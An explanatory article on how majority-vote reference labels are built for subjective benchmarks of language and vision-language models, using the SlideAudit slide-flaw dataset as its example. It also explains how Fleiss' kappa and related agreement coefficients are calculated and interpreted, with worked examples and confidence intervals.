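# Majority-vote labels and Fleiss' kappa in subjective evaluation datasets for language and vision-language models

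## What is a majority-vote label, and how is a subjective benchmark built from one?

A majority-vote label is the answer that more than half of a group of people gave when each of them judged the same item separately. The people are called annotators, and an item is one thing to be judged, such as a slide or a pair of app screens. Researchers use such labels to test language models, which work with text, and vision-language models, which also take images. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions, each with one answer that the builders treat as correct. This answer is called the reference label, and a model's score measures how closely its answers match the reference labels.

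Anyone can check the label on an arithmetic problem by redoing the sum, but there is no equivalent check for whether a slide looks cluttered. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls a labelling task subjective when people hold "diverse valid beliefs" about the correct label. The word "valid" excludes disagreement that arises because an annotator misread the instructions or clicked the wrong box. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank calls the legitimate kind of disagreement human label variation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates it from annotation error, which better training and clearer guidelines can often reduce. Both look the same in the data, where one annotator ticked a box and another did not.

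How much annotators disagree also depends on what they are asked. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group, asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, reached 73.9% average agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what the overall label frequencies would produce by chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The second group, given detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech, reached 93.7% average agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but was given only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15. Asking people to apply criteria therefore did little to raise agreement unless the criteria were detailed enough to decide cases.

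### Building SlideAudit

*SlideAudit* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of presentation slides with labelled design flaws, shows the whole procedure. To test whether models can find flaws in a slide, Zhang and colleagues first needed a list of possible flaws. They drafted 14 categories and gave them to 16 design students (seven senior undergraduates and nine Master's students). The students applied the categories to example slides, tried to invent slides the categories would fail on, and reported any categories that were vague or missing. A faculty member with more than 30 years in visual communication then reviewed the results and linked the flaws to principles of perception. The final taxonomy has 27 flaws, but Zhang and colleagues used only 19, because the other eight concern animation or consistency across a whole deck, which nobody can judge from a single slide.

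The slides began as 600 originals. Of these, 200 came from a government slide collection, 200 came from publicly shared Google Slides decks, and Google's Gemini generated the other 200. Scripts made three altered copies of each original, bringing the total to 2,400 slides. One copy had its alignment disturbed within objects, another had whole objects moved, resized or overlapped, and the third had its font sizes, weights and spacing changed. Because some originals were already poor, the labels were based on the flaws annotators identified in each slide rather than on how the scripts had altered it.

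Those annotators came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They needed a bachelor's degree and some experience with design or slide creation. Before starting the real task, they had to complete a tutorial and a practice round, then get a perfect score on a quiz about obvious flaws in ten sample slides. Of the people who started, 122 left before finishing the tutorial or passing the quiz, and Zhang and colleagues rejected another 15 for poor work. The remaining 145 each labelled 50 slides, considering 19 possible flaws. They took 78.7 minutes on average, or about a minute and a half per slide.

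SlideAudit's labels came from Prolific annotators, not from the 17 experts in Zhang and colleagues' formative study. Those experts, the students and the faculty member, shaped the list of flaws. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers build text datasets, distinguishes crowd workers, contractors with annotation experience, and experts in the domain. By that division, SlideAudit's annotators are crowd workers, though screened and trained. Their quiz result shows that they could spot obvious flaws, but not that they knew how a professional designer would judge a doubtful slide. When a model's answer differs from a SlideAudit label, it therefore differs from the judgment of at least two careful lay annotators, and a designer might agree with either the model or the annotators.

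SlideAudit used training and written definitions, so it is closer to the guideline group in the hate speech experiment than to the group that gave personal feelings. But the definitions still require judgment, and two people who know them well can disagree about a slide. For example, a layout is cluttered when the slide is "overloaded with visual elements", and text is too dense when there is too much of it for an effective presentation.

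### From three sets of ticks to one label

Three annotators independently reviewed each slide, with instructions to tick only the flaws they could identify with confidence. If at least two annotators ticked a flaw, Zhang and colleagues set the reference label for that flaw on that slide to "present". If all three ticked it, the label also got a "strong agreement" flag.

Zhang and colleagues print one finished entry in the notes that accompany the released files. The flaw is "Improper Text Styling", the response is true and the strong-agreement value is false. Together, these two values mean that two annotators ticked the flaw and the third did not. The table below puts that entry on an imagined slide with three invented entries and invented model answers.

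| Flaw | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Reference label | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper text styling | tick | tick | no tick | present | absent | false negative |
| Occluded content | tick | tick | tick | present, strong agreement | present | true positive |
| Misaligned elements | no tick | no tick | tick | absent | present | false positive |
| Insufficient contrast | no tick | no tick | no tick | absent | absent | true negative |

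The model makes two errors here. In both, one of the three annotators gave the same answer as the model, but the score does not reflect this agreement.

The rule also treats "present" and "absent" differently. A tick means that the annotator saw a flaw and felt sure of it, but a missing tick counts as a vote for "absent" whether the annotator found nothing, was unsure and left the box empty as instructed, or never considered that flaw. Since the flag marks only flaws that all three annotators ticked, a flaw that one annotator ticked gets the same label as a flaw that nobody ticked.

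The procedure yielded an average of 1.37 flaws per slide. Each of the 2,400 slides has a label for each of 19 possible flaws, and about 7% of these 45,600 labels are "present". No flaw received two or more votes on 28.7% of the slides, while three slides have nine flaws each. The most common flaw is occluded content, where one element hides another, found on 15.5% of slides. The rarest is inconsistent visual style, found on 18 slides (0.75%). Fleiss' kappa for the three annotators is 0.26, which Zhang and colleagues describe as fair agreement and close to the 0.29 in UICrit, an earlier dataset of critiques of mobile app screens.

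### From reference labels to a model's score

Because "present" is so rare, plain accuracy would be a poor score. A program that never reported any flaw would be right on about 93% of the labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore use F1, which ignores the true negatives and combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of the model's reported flaws that the reference labels confirm. Recall is the share of the flaws in the reference labels that the model reports. F1 is their harmonic mean, and in terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) it comes to

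$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose the reference labels mark misaligned elements on 30 of 200 slides, and a model reports them on 40 slides, including 21 of those 30. Precision is 21/40, or 0.525, recall is 21/30, or 0.70, and F1 is 42/70, or 0.60. Our imagined slide would add one false positive to this count and would also be counted for each of the other flaws. The model's final score, the macro F1, is the average of the 19 F1 values. Every flaw has equal weight, so in the full dataset the 18 slides with inconsistent visual style affect the score as much as the 372 with occluded content.

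The main test used 200 slides and three models: GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model was tested with four prompts, with and without a written description of the objects on the slide, for a total of 24 combinations. Macro F1 ranged from 0.476 to 0.655, and GPT-4o had both the lowest and highest scores. It scored lowest with a prompt that simply asked for design flaws, and highest when given the full list of 19 flaws, their definitions and the object descriptions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not reflect how current models perform.

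The prompt with the full list defined the flaws, but it also described occluded content as very common and inconsistent visual style as extremely rare. For irrelevant images it called for caution because the "people annotated it usually do not pay attention to visual content". Zhang and colleagues credit their taxonomy for the higher scores. It probably explains much of the gain, but part may come from these hints about how the annotators behaved. A model that follows the hint about images scores higher by overlooking what the annotators overlooked, which is reasonable when the target is a majority vote but has little to do with design.

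The choice of slides also affected the score. Three quarters of the 200 test slides had two or more flaws, compared with about 36% of the whole dataset. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best combination on all 2,400 slides, its macro F1 dropped from 0.655 to 0.578. Chance variation between runs seems minor by comparison, since three runs of GPT-4o on the test slides showed no detectable difference.

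*SlideAudit* does not report separate scores for the strong-agreement cases, although the flag makes this possible. GPT-4o's score of 0.655 would look rather good if the model mostly missed flaws that had split the annotators two to one, but it would be worrying if the model often missed flaws that all three had seen. The evaluation in *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a study of models that take both text and images, explicitly separates items on which annotators agreed from items on which they did not.

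Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which GPT-4o wrote two repair plans for each of 50 slides, one based on flaws it had found with the bare prompt and the other on flaws it had found with the full list. Three Master's students in design and human-computer interaction rated every step of both plans, and their majority vote again decided the result. At least one plan significantly improved 41 of the 50 slides, and the students preferred the plan based on the full list for 36 of those 41. Fleiss' kappa was 0.57 on whether a stated flaw was accurate, 0.52 on whether the fix was practical and 0.61 on which plan was better.

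The students' task differed too much from the crowd workers' for a comparison of these values with 0.26 to show which group agrees better. The Prolific annotators had to search a slide for 19 kinds of flaw, while the students read a description of a flaw that someone had already found and said whether it was right. The students also rated only 9.6% of steps as resting on an incorrect flaw when the full list was used. Against the two-of-three labels, GPT-4o's precision with that list was 0.668, so roughly a third of its reports counted as wrong. The two figures count different things on different sets of slides, so the gap is only suggestive. But it is what one would expect if cautious annotators had left real flaws unticked, or if people tend to accept a flaw once someone has pointed it out.

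### Why builders want one answer per item

Users of the two-of-three rule know that it discards information, but they accept the loss because a single answer per item makes scoring easy. A model's score is the fraction of its answers that match the labels. Different research groups can also test different models against the same labels and report the results in one table. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which uses language models as annotators, chooses a majority vote for similar reasons, noting that the rule is simple to interpret, needs no training data and has no settings to tune.

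A majority vote also offers some protection against a careless annotator. In SlideAudit, which uses a two-of-three rule, someone who ticks boxes at random cannot create a "present" label unless another annotator ticks the same box. A careless annotator can still affect the labels, though. If one annotator ticks nothing, both of the others must tick a box for it to count as "present", and if one ticks everything, only one of the others has to.

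*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides direct evidence that majority voting makes labels more stable. Three people coded each text, and researchers compared language models first with the individual coders and then with the two-of-three majority. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.08 higher on average with the majority. Part of the disagreement between a model and any one coder therefore comes from that coder's own variation, which voting partly cancels. But a majority label doesn't show whether the variation it removes was carelessness or a defensible minority view. Xu and colleagues therefore object that majority voting, though convenient, risks hiding real differences of perspective.

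The practice is nevertheless widespread. In the 2023 survey of text datasets, 34% of the papers that had several labels to combine reported a majority vote, 14% had someone settle each item by hand and 1% used a statistical model of the annotators. Another 46% did not make their method clear. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) describes majority voting as common practice for subjective annotation and uses three annotators per social media post. For graphic design, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same method as SlideAudit in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* They altered professional designs, trained annotators with a tutorial, asked them for a yes or no on each flaw and took the majority answer. On the yes-or-no task, GPT-5 matched those answers 72.5% of the time and GPT-4o 70.3%. These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with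 SlideAudit's F1 scores.

### What SlideAudit leaves open

A kappa of 0.26 could result from annotators seeing slides differently, but kappa also depends on how rare the flaws are, and only about 7% of the labels are "present". It is unclear how far a two-of-three label can be trusted, since another three people from Prolific might have voted the other way. The unanimous cases may have the soundest labels in the dataset, or they may just be the easy ones, in which case a high score on them would show little about how a model handles the slides that people disagree about.

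## How is Fleiss' kappa calculated, and what moves it up or down?

Zhang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 for agreement among SlideAudit's annotators. Joseph Fleiss introduced this measure in 1971 for studies in which several people sort the same items into categories. Every item needs the same number of annotators, but different items can have different annotators. SlideAudit fits this design because each slide had three annotators from a much larger group.

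Fleiss' kappa compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. Expected agreement is the share of pairs who would match if everyone picked labels at random, at the frequencies those labels have in the whole dataset. Kappa is observed agreement minus expected agreement, divided by the largest possible difference, which is 100% minus expected agreement.

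### The calculation, step by step

Let there be $N$ items, $n$ annotators per item and $k$ possible labels, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of annotators who gave item $i$ the label $j$. The agreement on one item is the share of its annotator pairs who match:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With three annotators and a yes-or-no question, $P_i$ can take only two values. It is 1 when all three agree and 1/3 when they split two to one, because a two-to-one split leaves one matching pair out of three. Observed agreement is the average over all items:

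$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i$$

Expected agreement needs only the overall share $p_j$ of each label. Two random draws both give label $j$ with probability $p_j^2$, so

$$p_j = \frac{1}{Nn} \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_{ij}, \qquad P_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose three designers each judge ten designs for the same flaw. The number of designers who see it in each design is 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

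| Designers who see the flaw | Number of designs | Matching pairs per design | Agreement per design | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | flawed |
| 2 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | flawed |
| 1 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | not flawed |
| 0 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 | not flawed |

Five designs have full agreement and five have an agreement of 1/3, so observed agreement is (5 + 5/3)/10, or 2/3. The designers gave 10 ticks out of a possible 30, so the label "flawed" has a share of 1/3 and "not flawed" a share of 2/3. Expected agreement is 1/9 + 4/9, or 5/9, and

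$$\kappa = \frac{2/3 - 5/9}{1 - 5/9} = \frac{1/9}{4/9} = 0.25$$

The designers' Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, which means their agreement was a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. The majority vote labels three designs as flawed and seven as not flawed, but on five of the ten designs, one designer disagreed with the majority.

For yes-or-no questions, the same kappa has a second form that is easier to interpret. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are ticks, and let $a$ be the chance that a second annotator ticks an item, given that a first annotator ticked it. Then

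$$\kappa = \frac{a - p}{1 - p}$$

Each of the ten ticks above can be compared with two other designers' answers, which makes 20 comparisons. In ten of them the other designer also gave a tick, so $a$ is 0.5. The chance of a tick is therefore 50% when another designer has given one, compared with 33% overall, and kappa is (1/2 − 1/3)/(2/3), which is again 0.25.

### Why kappa falls when a flaw is rare

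Prevalence is how often annotators use a label across the dataset. It can change kappa a lot even when observed agreement stays the same. Suppose two annotators judge 100 designs and agree on 90 of them. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Share of answers that are ticks | Both tick | Only one ticks | Neither ticks | Expected agreement | Kappa | Chance that the other annotator matches a tick |
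|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.820 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 5% | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0% |

When ticks are rare, two people who tick at random will usually agree, because both will leave most boxes empty. If 5% of boxes are ticked, random ticking would produce 90.5% agreement. The annotators agreed 90% of the time, which is slightly less than that, so kappa is negative.

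This behaviour is now known as the "kappa paradox". Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti made it well known in two 1990 papers titled *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, counts it among kappa's "many well-documented deficiencies". The effect can be extreme in small samples. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models on one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. On another attribute they agreed on all 14, and kappa was again reported as 0.00. The second zero is probably a software convention, because when every score is identical, expected agreement is 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Adding annotators does not remove the problem. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, a study of animal welfare indicators with three raters, found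 very low Fleiss' kappa in some cases where observed agreement was high.

Kappa is not obviously wrong in these cases, though. In the bottom row of the table, each annotator ticked five designs on average, and they never ticked the same one. Their 90% agreement comes entirely from designs that both left blank. They have shown no sign of recognising the same flaws, so if that is what we want to measure, a kappa near zero is a fair summary. A dataset with few flaws also gives annotators few chances to show that they see the same ones, so high overall agreement on it is weak evidence that they do.

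In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), for example, three language models labeled the same set of answers on several yes-or-no categories. They agreed on a high percentage of answers in the "Resource" category, but only because each model marked nearly all of them "False". Kappa was low because the models disagreed about which few answers should be marked "True".

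Two further datasets show that the reliability of annotations depends on which label matters. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked annotations and judged nearly all of them correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, a two-annotator relative of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.067. If the experts flagged errors at similar rates, these figures imply that they flagged roughly 4% of the annotations, and that a second expert confirmed a flag only about one time in ten. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.411 on data where 11.8% of the answers were "yes". Observed agreement works out at about 88%, lower than among the experts, but a second annotator would have confirmed a "yes" nearly half the time. The experts' data is good evidence that most of the annotations were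 correct, but the *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* data would be a much better basis for a benchmark of error detection, for which the experts' data would be poor.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* therefore recommends replacing kappa with two percentages, one for agreement on positive ratings and one for negative ratings. These are 50% and 94% in the middle row of the table, and 0% and 95% in the bottom row. They show that the annotators agree much more about clean designs than about flawed ones, which is not apparent from the middle row's raw agreement of 90% or kappa of 0.44. The two percentages don't correct for chance, so they are more useful alongside kappa than as a replacement.

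### An illustration with SlideAudit

SlideAudit has rare flaws and a low kappa, so it is worth working out what observed agreement its 0.26 might correspond to. As an illustration, suppose this is a single kappa pooled over all the yes-or-no decisions on the 19 flaws. About 7% of the majority labels are "present". The share of individual boxes that annotators ticked is probably higher, since some ticks never got a second vote, so take a range from 7% to 12%. Rearranging the formula gives

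$$\bar{P} = 1 - (1 - \kappa)\cdot 2p(1-p)$$

which is 0.90 for 7% and 0.84 for 12%. On these assumptions, two annotators of the same slide matched on about 84% to 90% of their decisions. But when one annotator ticked a flaw, another ticked the same flaw only 31% to 35% of the time. The high figure comes mostly from empty boxes. A model that takes the SlideAudit test has to find the ticked ones, so for this purpose the low figure is more informative.

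The same kind of arithmetic can rule out prevalence as the main cause of a difference in kappa. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, kappa was 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.20 with personal feelings. If the experiment's average agreement figures count matching pairs, the agreement expected by chance was about 71% with guidelines and 67% with personal feelings. These baselines are close, so nearly all of the difference in kappa came from how often annotators matched.

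### What else moves kappa

**The number of labels.** The equal-accuracy model assumes that each item has a true label and that every annotator independently finds it with the same probability. Suppose this probability is 85%, all labels are equally common, and annotators who miss the true label pick among the others at random. With two labels, pairs of annotators agree 74.5% of the time and kappa is 0.49. With five labels, they agree slightly less often, 72.8% of the time, but kappa is 0.66 because the agreement expected by chance falls from 50% to 20%. A kappa for "cluttered or not" therefore can't be compared with one for five layout types, even if the annotators are equally good at both tasks. Extra labels can also lower kappa when annotators can't tell some of them apart.

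**Ordered scales.** On a scale from 1 to 5, Fleiss' kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a full disagreement, just like ratings of 1 and 5. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people scored a chatbot's answers to 43 questions for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2. All three gave the same score on 55.8% of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.519. Krippendorff's alpha, set to treat the scores as ordered, was 0.687, because many of the disagreements were between 1 and 2.

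Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa also give partial credit, but the amount depends on the weights. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference receives a quarter of the maximum penalty with linear weights and a sixteenth with quadratic weights. A simpler rule, which counts any two ratings within one point as agreeing, can be nearly uninformative. *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (Sadi, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based scorer with three language models on 15,000 app screens. The scorer and the model were within one point of each other on 43.0% to 99.5% of screens, depending on the model, the input and the quality being rated. This agreement was never more than 4 percentage points above chance, and it was below chance in six of the 18 comparisons.

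**Different thresholds.** Two annotators may rank designs identically from best to worst but differ in how bad a design must be before they tick it. Suppose the lenient one ticks 45 of 100 designs and the strict one ticks 15, all of them among the 45. They agree on 70 designs, but Fleiss' kappa is only 0.29. SlideAudit's instruction to tick only confident cases allows this, since people differ in how sure they need to be.

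Sadi and colleagues measured a similar effect in their automated ratings. The language models rated usability an average of 0.19 to 1.40 points lower than the rule-based scorer did. Removing the average gap from each of the 18 comparisons raised mean kappa from 0.033 to 0.072. So a constant offset explained part of the disagreement, but without it the two kinds of rating still agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

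A dataset that labels many flaws can have one kappa for each flaw or a single kappa pooled across all of them, and the pooled value can be misleadingly high. If annotators tick "cluttered" on half of all slides and "inconsistent visual style" on 2%, both at random, kappa is 0 for each flaw. The pooled kappa is 0.30, because all the annotators tick the first flaw often and the second rarely. In general, if annotators tick at random within each question, the pooled kappa is the variance of the questions' tick rates divided by $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average rate.

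Differences in how often each flaw is ticked could explain only a little of SlideAudit's pooled kappa of 0.26. If individual ticks vary across flaws about as much as the majority labels do (from 0.75% to 15.5% of slides), annotators who ticked each flaw at random, at that flaw's own rate, would get a pooled kappa of at most 0.08. But pooling could still hide large differences in agreement between flaws. For example, annotators might agree well on occluded content and hardly at all on visual hierarchy. For this reason, *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which extends Fleiss' kappa to items with several labels at once, advises researchers to calculate and check the value for each category.

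### Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Several other coefficients have the same form as Fleiss' kappa: (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). For unordered labels, they differ mainly in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance.

William Scott's pi (1955) measures agreement between two annotators and assumes that both use each label at the same overall frequency. Jacob Cohen's kappa (1960) also takes two annotators but uses each person's own label frequencies. Fleiss presented his coefficient as a generalisation of Cohen's, but Gwet points out that with two annotators it reduces to Scott's pi.

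For the lenient and strict annotators above, expected agreement is 0.58 under Scott's pi and 0.535 under Cohen's kappa, so the coefficients are 0.29 and 0.35. If both annotators had ticked 30 designs and again agreed on 70, both coefficients would be 0.29. Cohen's kappa is therefore higher when annotators differ in how often they tick, which is the other paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described. Cohen's kappa makes sense when the same two raters label everything and their different habits are taken as given. When a benchmark treats its annotators as interchangeable, a difference in habits makes the labels less reliable, so Scott's pi or Fleiss' kappa is the better choice.

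Klaus Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa for complete data with unordered labels. It calculates expected agreement by drawing two different answers from the pool, so that no answer can match itself. This makes alpha slightly higher:

$$\alpha = \kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{Nn}$$

For the ten designs, alpha is 0.25 + 0.75/30, or 0.275. With thousands of items, the difference from Fleiss' kappa is negligible. Alpha is more useful than Fleiss' kappa when some annotators skipped items or when the labels are ordered or numeric, but prevalence still affects it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, lists alpha as moderately sensitive to imbalance and Fleiss' kappa as highly sensitive, but the two are practically equal on a large, complete set of yes-or-no labels. The guide also equates two-annotator alpha with Cohen's kappa, but it approaches Scott's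 pi as the number of items grows.

Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid the kappa paradox. For $k$ labels, its expected agreement is

$$P_e = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(1-p_j)$$

With two labels, this is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when the labels are equally common and shrinks towards zero as one becomes rare. AC1 for the ten designs is (2/3 − 4/9)/(5/9), or 0.40. For the three rows of the prevalence table, it is 0.80, 0.88 and 0.89. It rises as the flaw becomes rarer and is highest where the two annotators never ticked the same design. The data from Schmidt and colleagues with 11.8% "yes" answers had an AC1 of 0.846 and a kappa of 0.411. AC1 is a reasonable second figure when nearly all items get the same label and agreement on that label matters. For a benchmark about rare flaws, AC1 can be high even when annotators agree very poorly on which items have the flaw.

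Another alternative is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which treats all labels as equally likely whatever their actual frequencies:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{k\bar{P} - 1}{k - 1}$$

For yes-or-no questions, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the percentage agreement. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, uses PABAK instead of Cohen's kappa because its validators found nearly all the translations they checked acceptable. This is sensible, since the question was whether the translations were acceptable in general. But the audit calls the result "almost perfect" on the verbal scale that Landis and Koch made for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1, because AC1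 values are not comparable with kappa, and the same objection applies to PABAK.

| Coefficient | What counts as chance | Ten designs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (Scott's pi for two annotators) | Everyone draws at the overall label frequencies | 0.25 | Interchangeable annotators, unordered labels, equal numbers per item |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator draws at their own frequencies | Needs each designer's own ticks | Two fixed annotators who both label every item |
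| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss, but no answer can match itself | 0.275 | Missing labels, ordered or numeric scales |
| Gwet's AC1 | Chance matches become rarer as one label dominates | 0.40 | A second figure when agreement on a dominant label matters |
| PABAK | All labels are equally likely | 0.33 | Restating observed agreement on a scale where 0 means an even guess |

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, argue that the idea of chance shared by kappa, pi and alpha presumes that people deliberately label at random as much as possible, which careful annotators do not do. They cite a 2022 experiment that compared seven measures with the true reliability of 384 coding sessions. Percentage agreement tracked true reliability far better than kappa, pi or alpha did (0.841 against 0.312 on the experiment's measure of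 explained variation). These three tracked how evenly the labels were spread almost as closely as they tracked reliability.

The experiment seriously challenges kappa as a general measure of annotators' quality, but it needed a standard for correct answers, which subjective benchmarks lack. Percentage agreement can also be high by chance, and the 99.5% agreement in the app-screen ratings could be close to the chance level. Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing two or more measures to suit the situation. For rare design flaws, the most useful set is probably observed agreement, prevalence and kappa for each flaw. A reader can use these to work out how often a second annotator confirmed a flaw that the first had ticked.

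### Why kappa needs a confidence interval

In a small sample, a single item can change kappa a lot. In the ten-design example, removing the one design that all three designers ticked lowers kappa from 0.25 to 0.04. A different ten designs could easily have included two such designs or none. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples of designs and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the kappa of the whole population of designs.

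Gwet gives a formula that works for Fleiss' kappa. First, calculate a value for each item:

$$\kappa_i^{*} = \frac{P_i - P_e}{1-P_e} - 2(1-\kappa)\,\frac{P_{e|i} - P_e}{1-P_e}, \qquad P_{e|i} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \frac{n_{ij}}{n}$$

The first term is the item's own agreement on kappa's scale, and the second allows for the item's effect on the overall label frequencies. The average of these values is kappa itself, and their spread gives its variance:

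$$\operatorname{Var}(\kappa) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\kappa_i^{*} - \kappa\right)^2$$

In the example, the value is 1.75 for the design with three ticks, −0.125 for those with two, −0.5 for those with one and 0.625 for those with none. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.23. The 95% interval, using the t-distribution for a sample of ten, runs from −0.27 to 0.77, so the data is compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and very good agreement. With the same mix of votes, the interval would be about 0.11 to 0.39 for 100 designs and about 0.21 to 0.29 for 1,000.

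Researchers have often used the wrong formula for the standard error of Fleiss' kappa. The formula that Fleiss and two colleagues published in 1979 holds only if annotators agree no more than chance predicts. It can be used to test whether kappa differs from zero, but not to measure how precise a kappa of 0.25 or 0.56 is. Gwet found it used for the second purpose anyway, including in the statistics program SPSS. He simulated 3,500 items with seven raters, five categories and a true kappa of 0.56, and drew 100,000 samples at each of several sizes. Confidence intervals based on the 1979 formula contained the true value in only 56% to 60% of samples, compared with 93% to 95% for his own formula.

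Even the right formula assumes that items are independent, but those in SlideAudit are not, because the same three people made all 19 decisions about a slide and each original slide appears in four versions. Treating the 45,600 labels as separate items would make the confidence interval far too narrow. A bootstrap can account for this dependence by drawing 600 original slides at random with replacement, keeping all the versions and labels of each, and recalculating kappa. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval still reflects only the choice of slides, and recruiting different annotators would add more variation.

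Agreement can be poor even when the interval around kappa is narrow. With 15,000 screens, Sadi and colleagues could distinguish kappa from zero in 15 of their 18 comparisons, although it was below 0.15 in all but one. Intervals matter most for comparing two kappas. Schmidt and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421 with an interval from 0.335 to 0.505, so a kappa of 0.36 or 0.48 on another dataset would not clearly indicate worse or better agreement. The gap between SlideAudit's 0.26 and the 0.29 of UICrit, an app-screen dataset, may also be noise. These two datasets use different labels at different frequencies, so their similar kappas do not show that their annotators agreed equally often.

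## What does a low kappa mean when experts judge design or quality?

Zhang and colleagues describe SlideAudit's kappa of 0.26 as "fair agreement". The word "fair" goes back to Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, who gave each range of kappa a verbal label:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0.00 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
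| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as an aid to discussing one medical example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, reviewed the records of 218 patients and sorted them into four diagnostic classes for multiple sclerosis, from certain to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa works out to about 0.21 and 0.30 respectively, so both results are "fair", like SlideAudit's.

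The label leaves out most of what a doctor would want to know. For 86% of the Winnipeg patients, the neurologists were at most one class apart. Where they differed, the Winnipeg neurologist gave the more certain diagnosis in 70 of 85 cases. That neurologist considered 56% of the Winnipeg patients certain cases, while the New Orleans neurologist considered only 30% certain. The investigators wanted to compare the disease in different places, and this systematic difference between the doctors is a serious problem for that purpose because it could be mistaken for a difference between the two cities. The same diagnoses might be good enough for deciding which patients to examine again. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes from the University of York, makes the general point that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

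### Comparing one panel with another

Many journals expect a kappa of about 0.6 or more. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, consider this unreasonable for subjective work. They argue that the convention suited a time when two graduate students would label a balanced set of items from detailed guidelines. Crowd workers differ much more in culture and training, many datasets are now about rare events (which itself lowers kappa), and some questions stay ambiguous however carefully researchers ask them. Typical values are 0.2 to 0.4 for the toxicity of online discussions and 0.3 to 0.5 for preference tests. A threshold of 0.6 would reject datasets in these ranges regardless of how well they were built.

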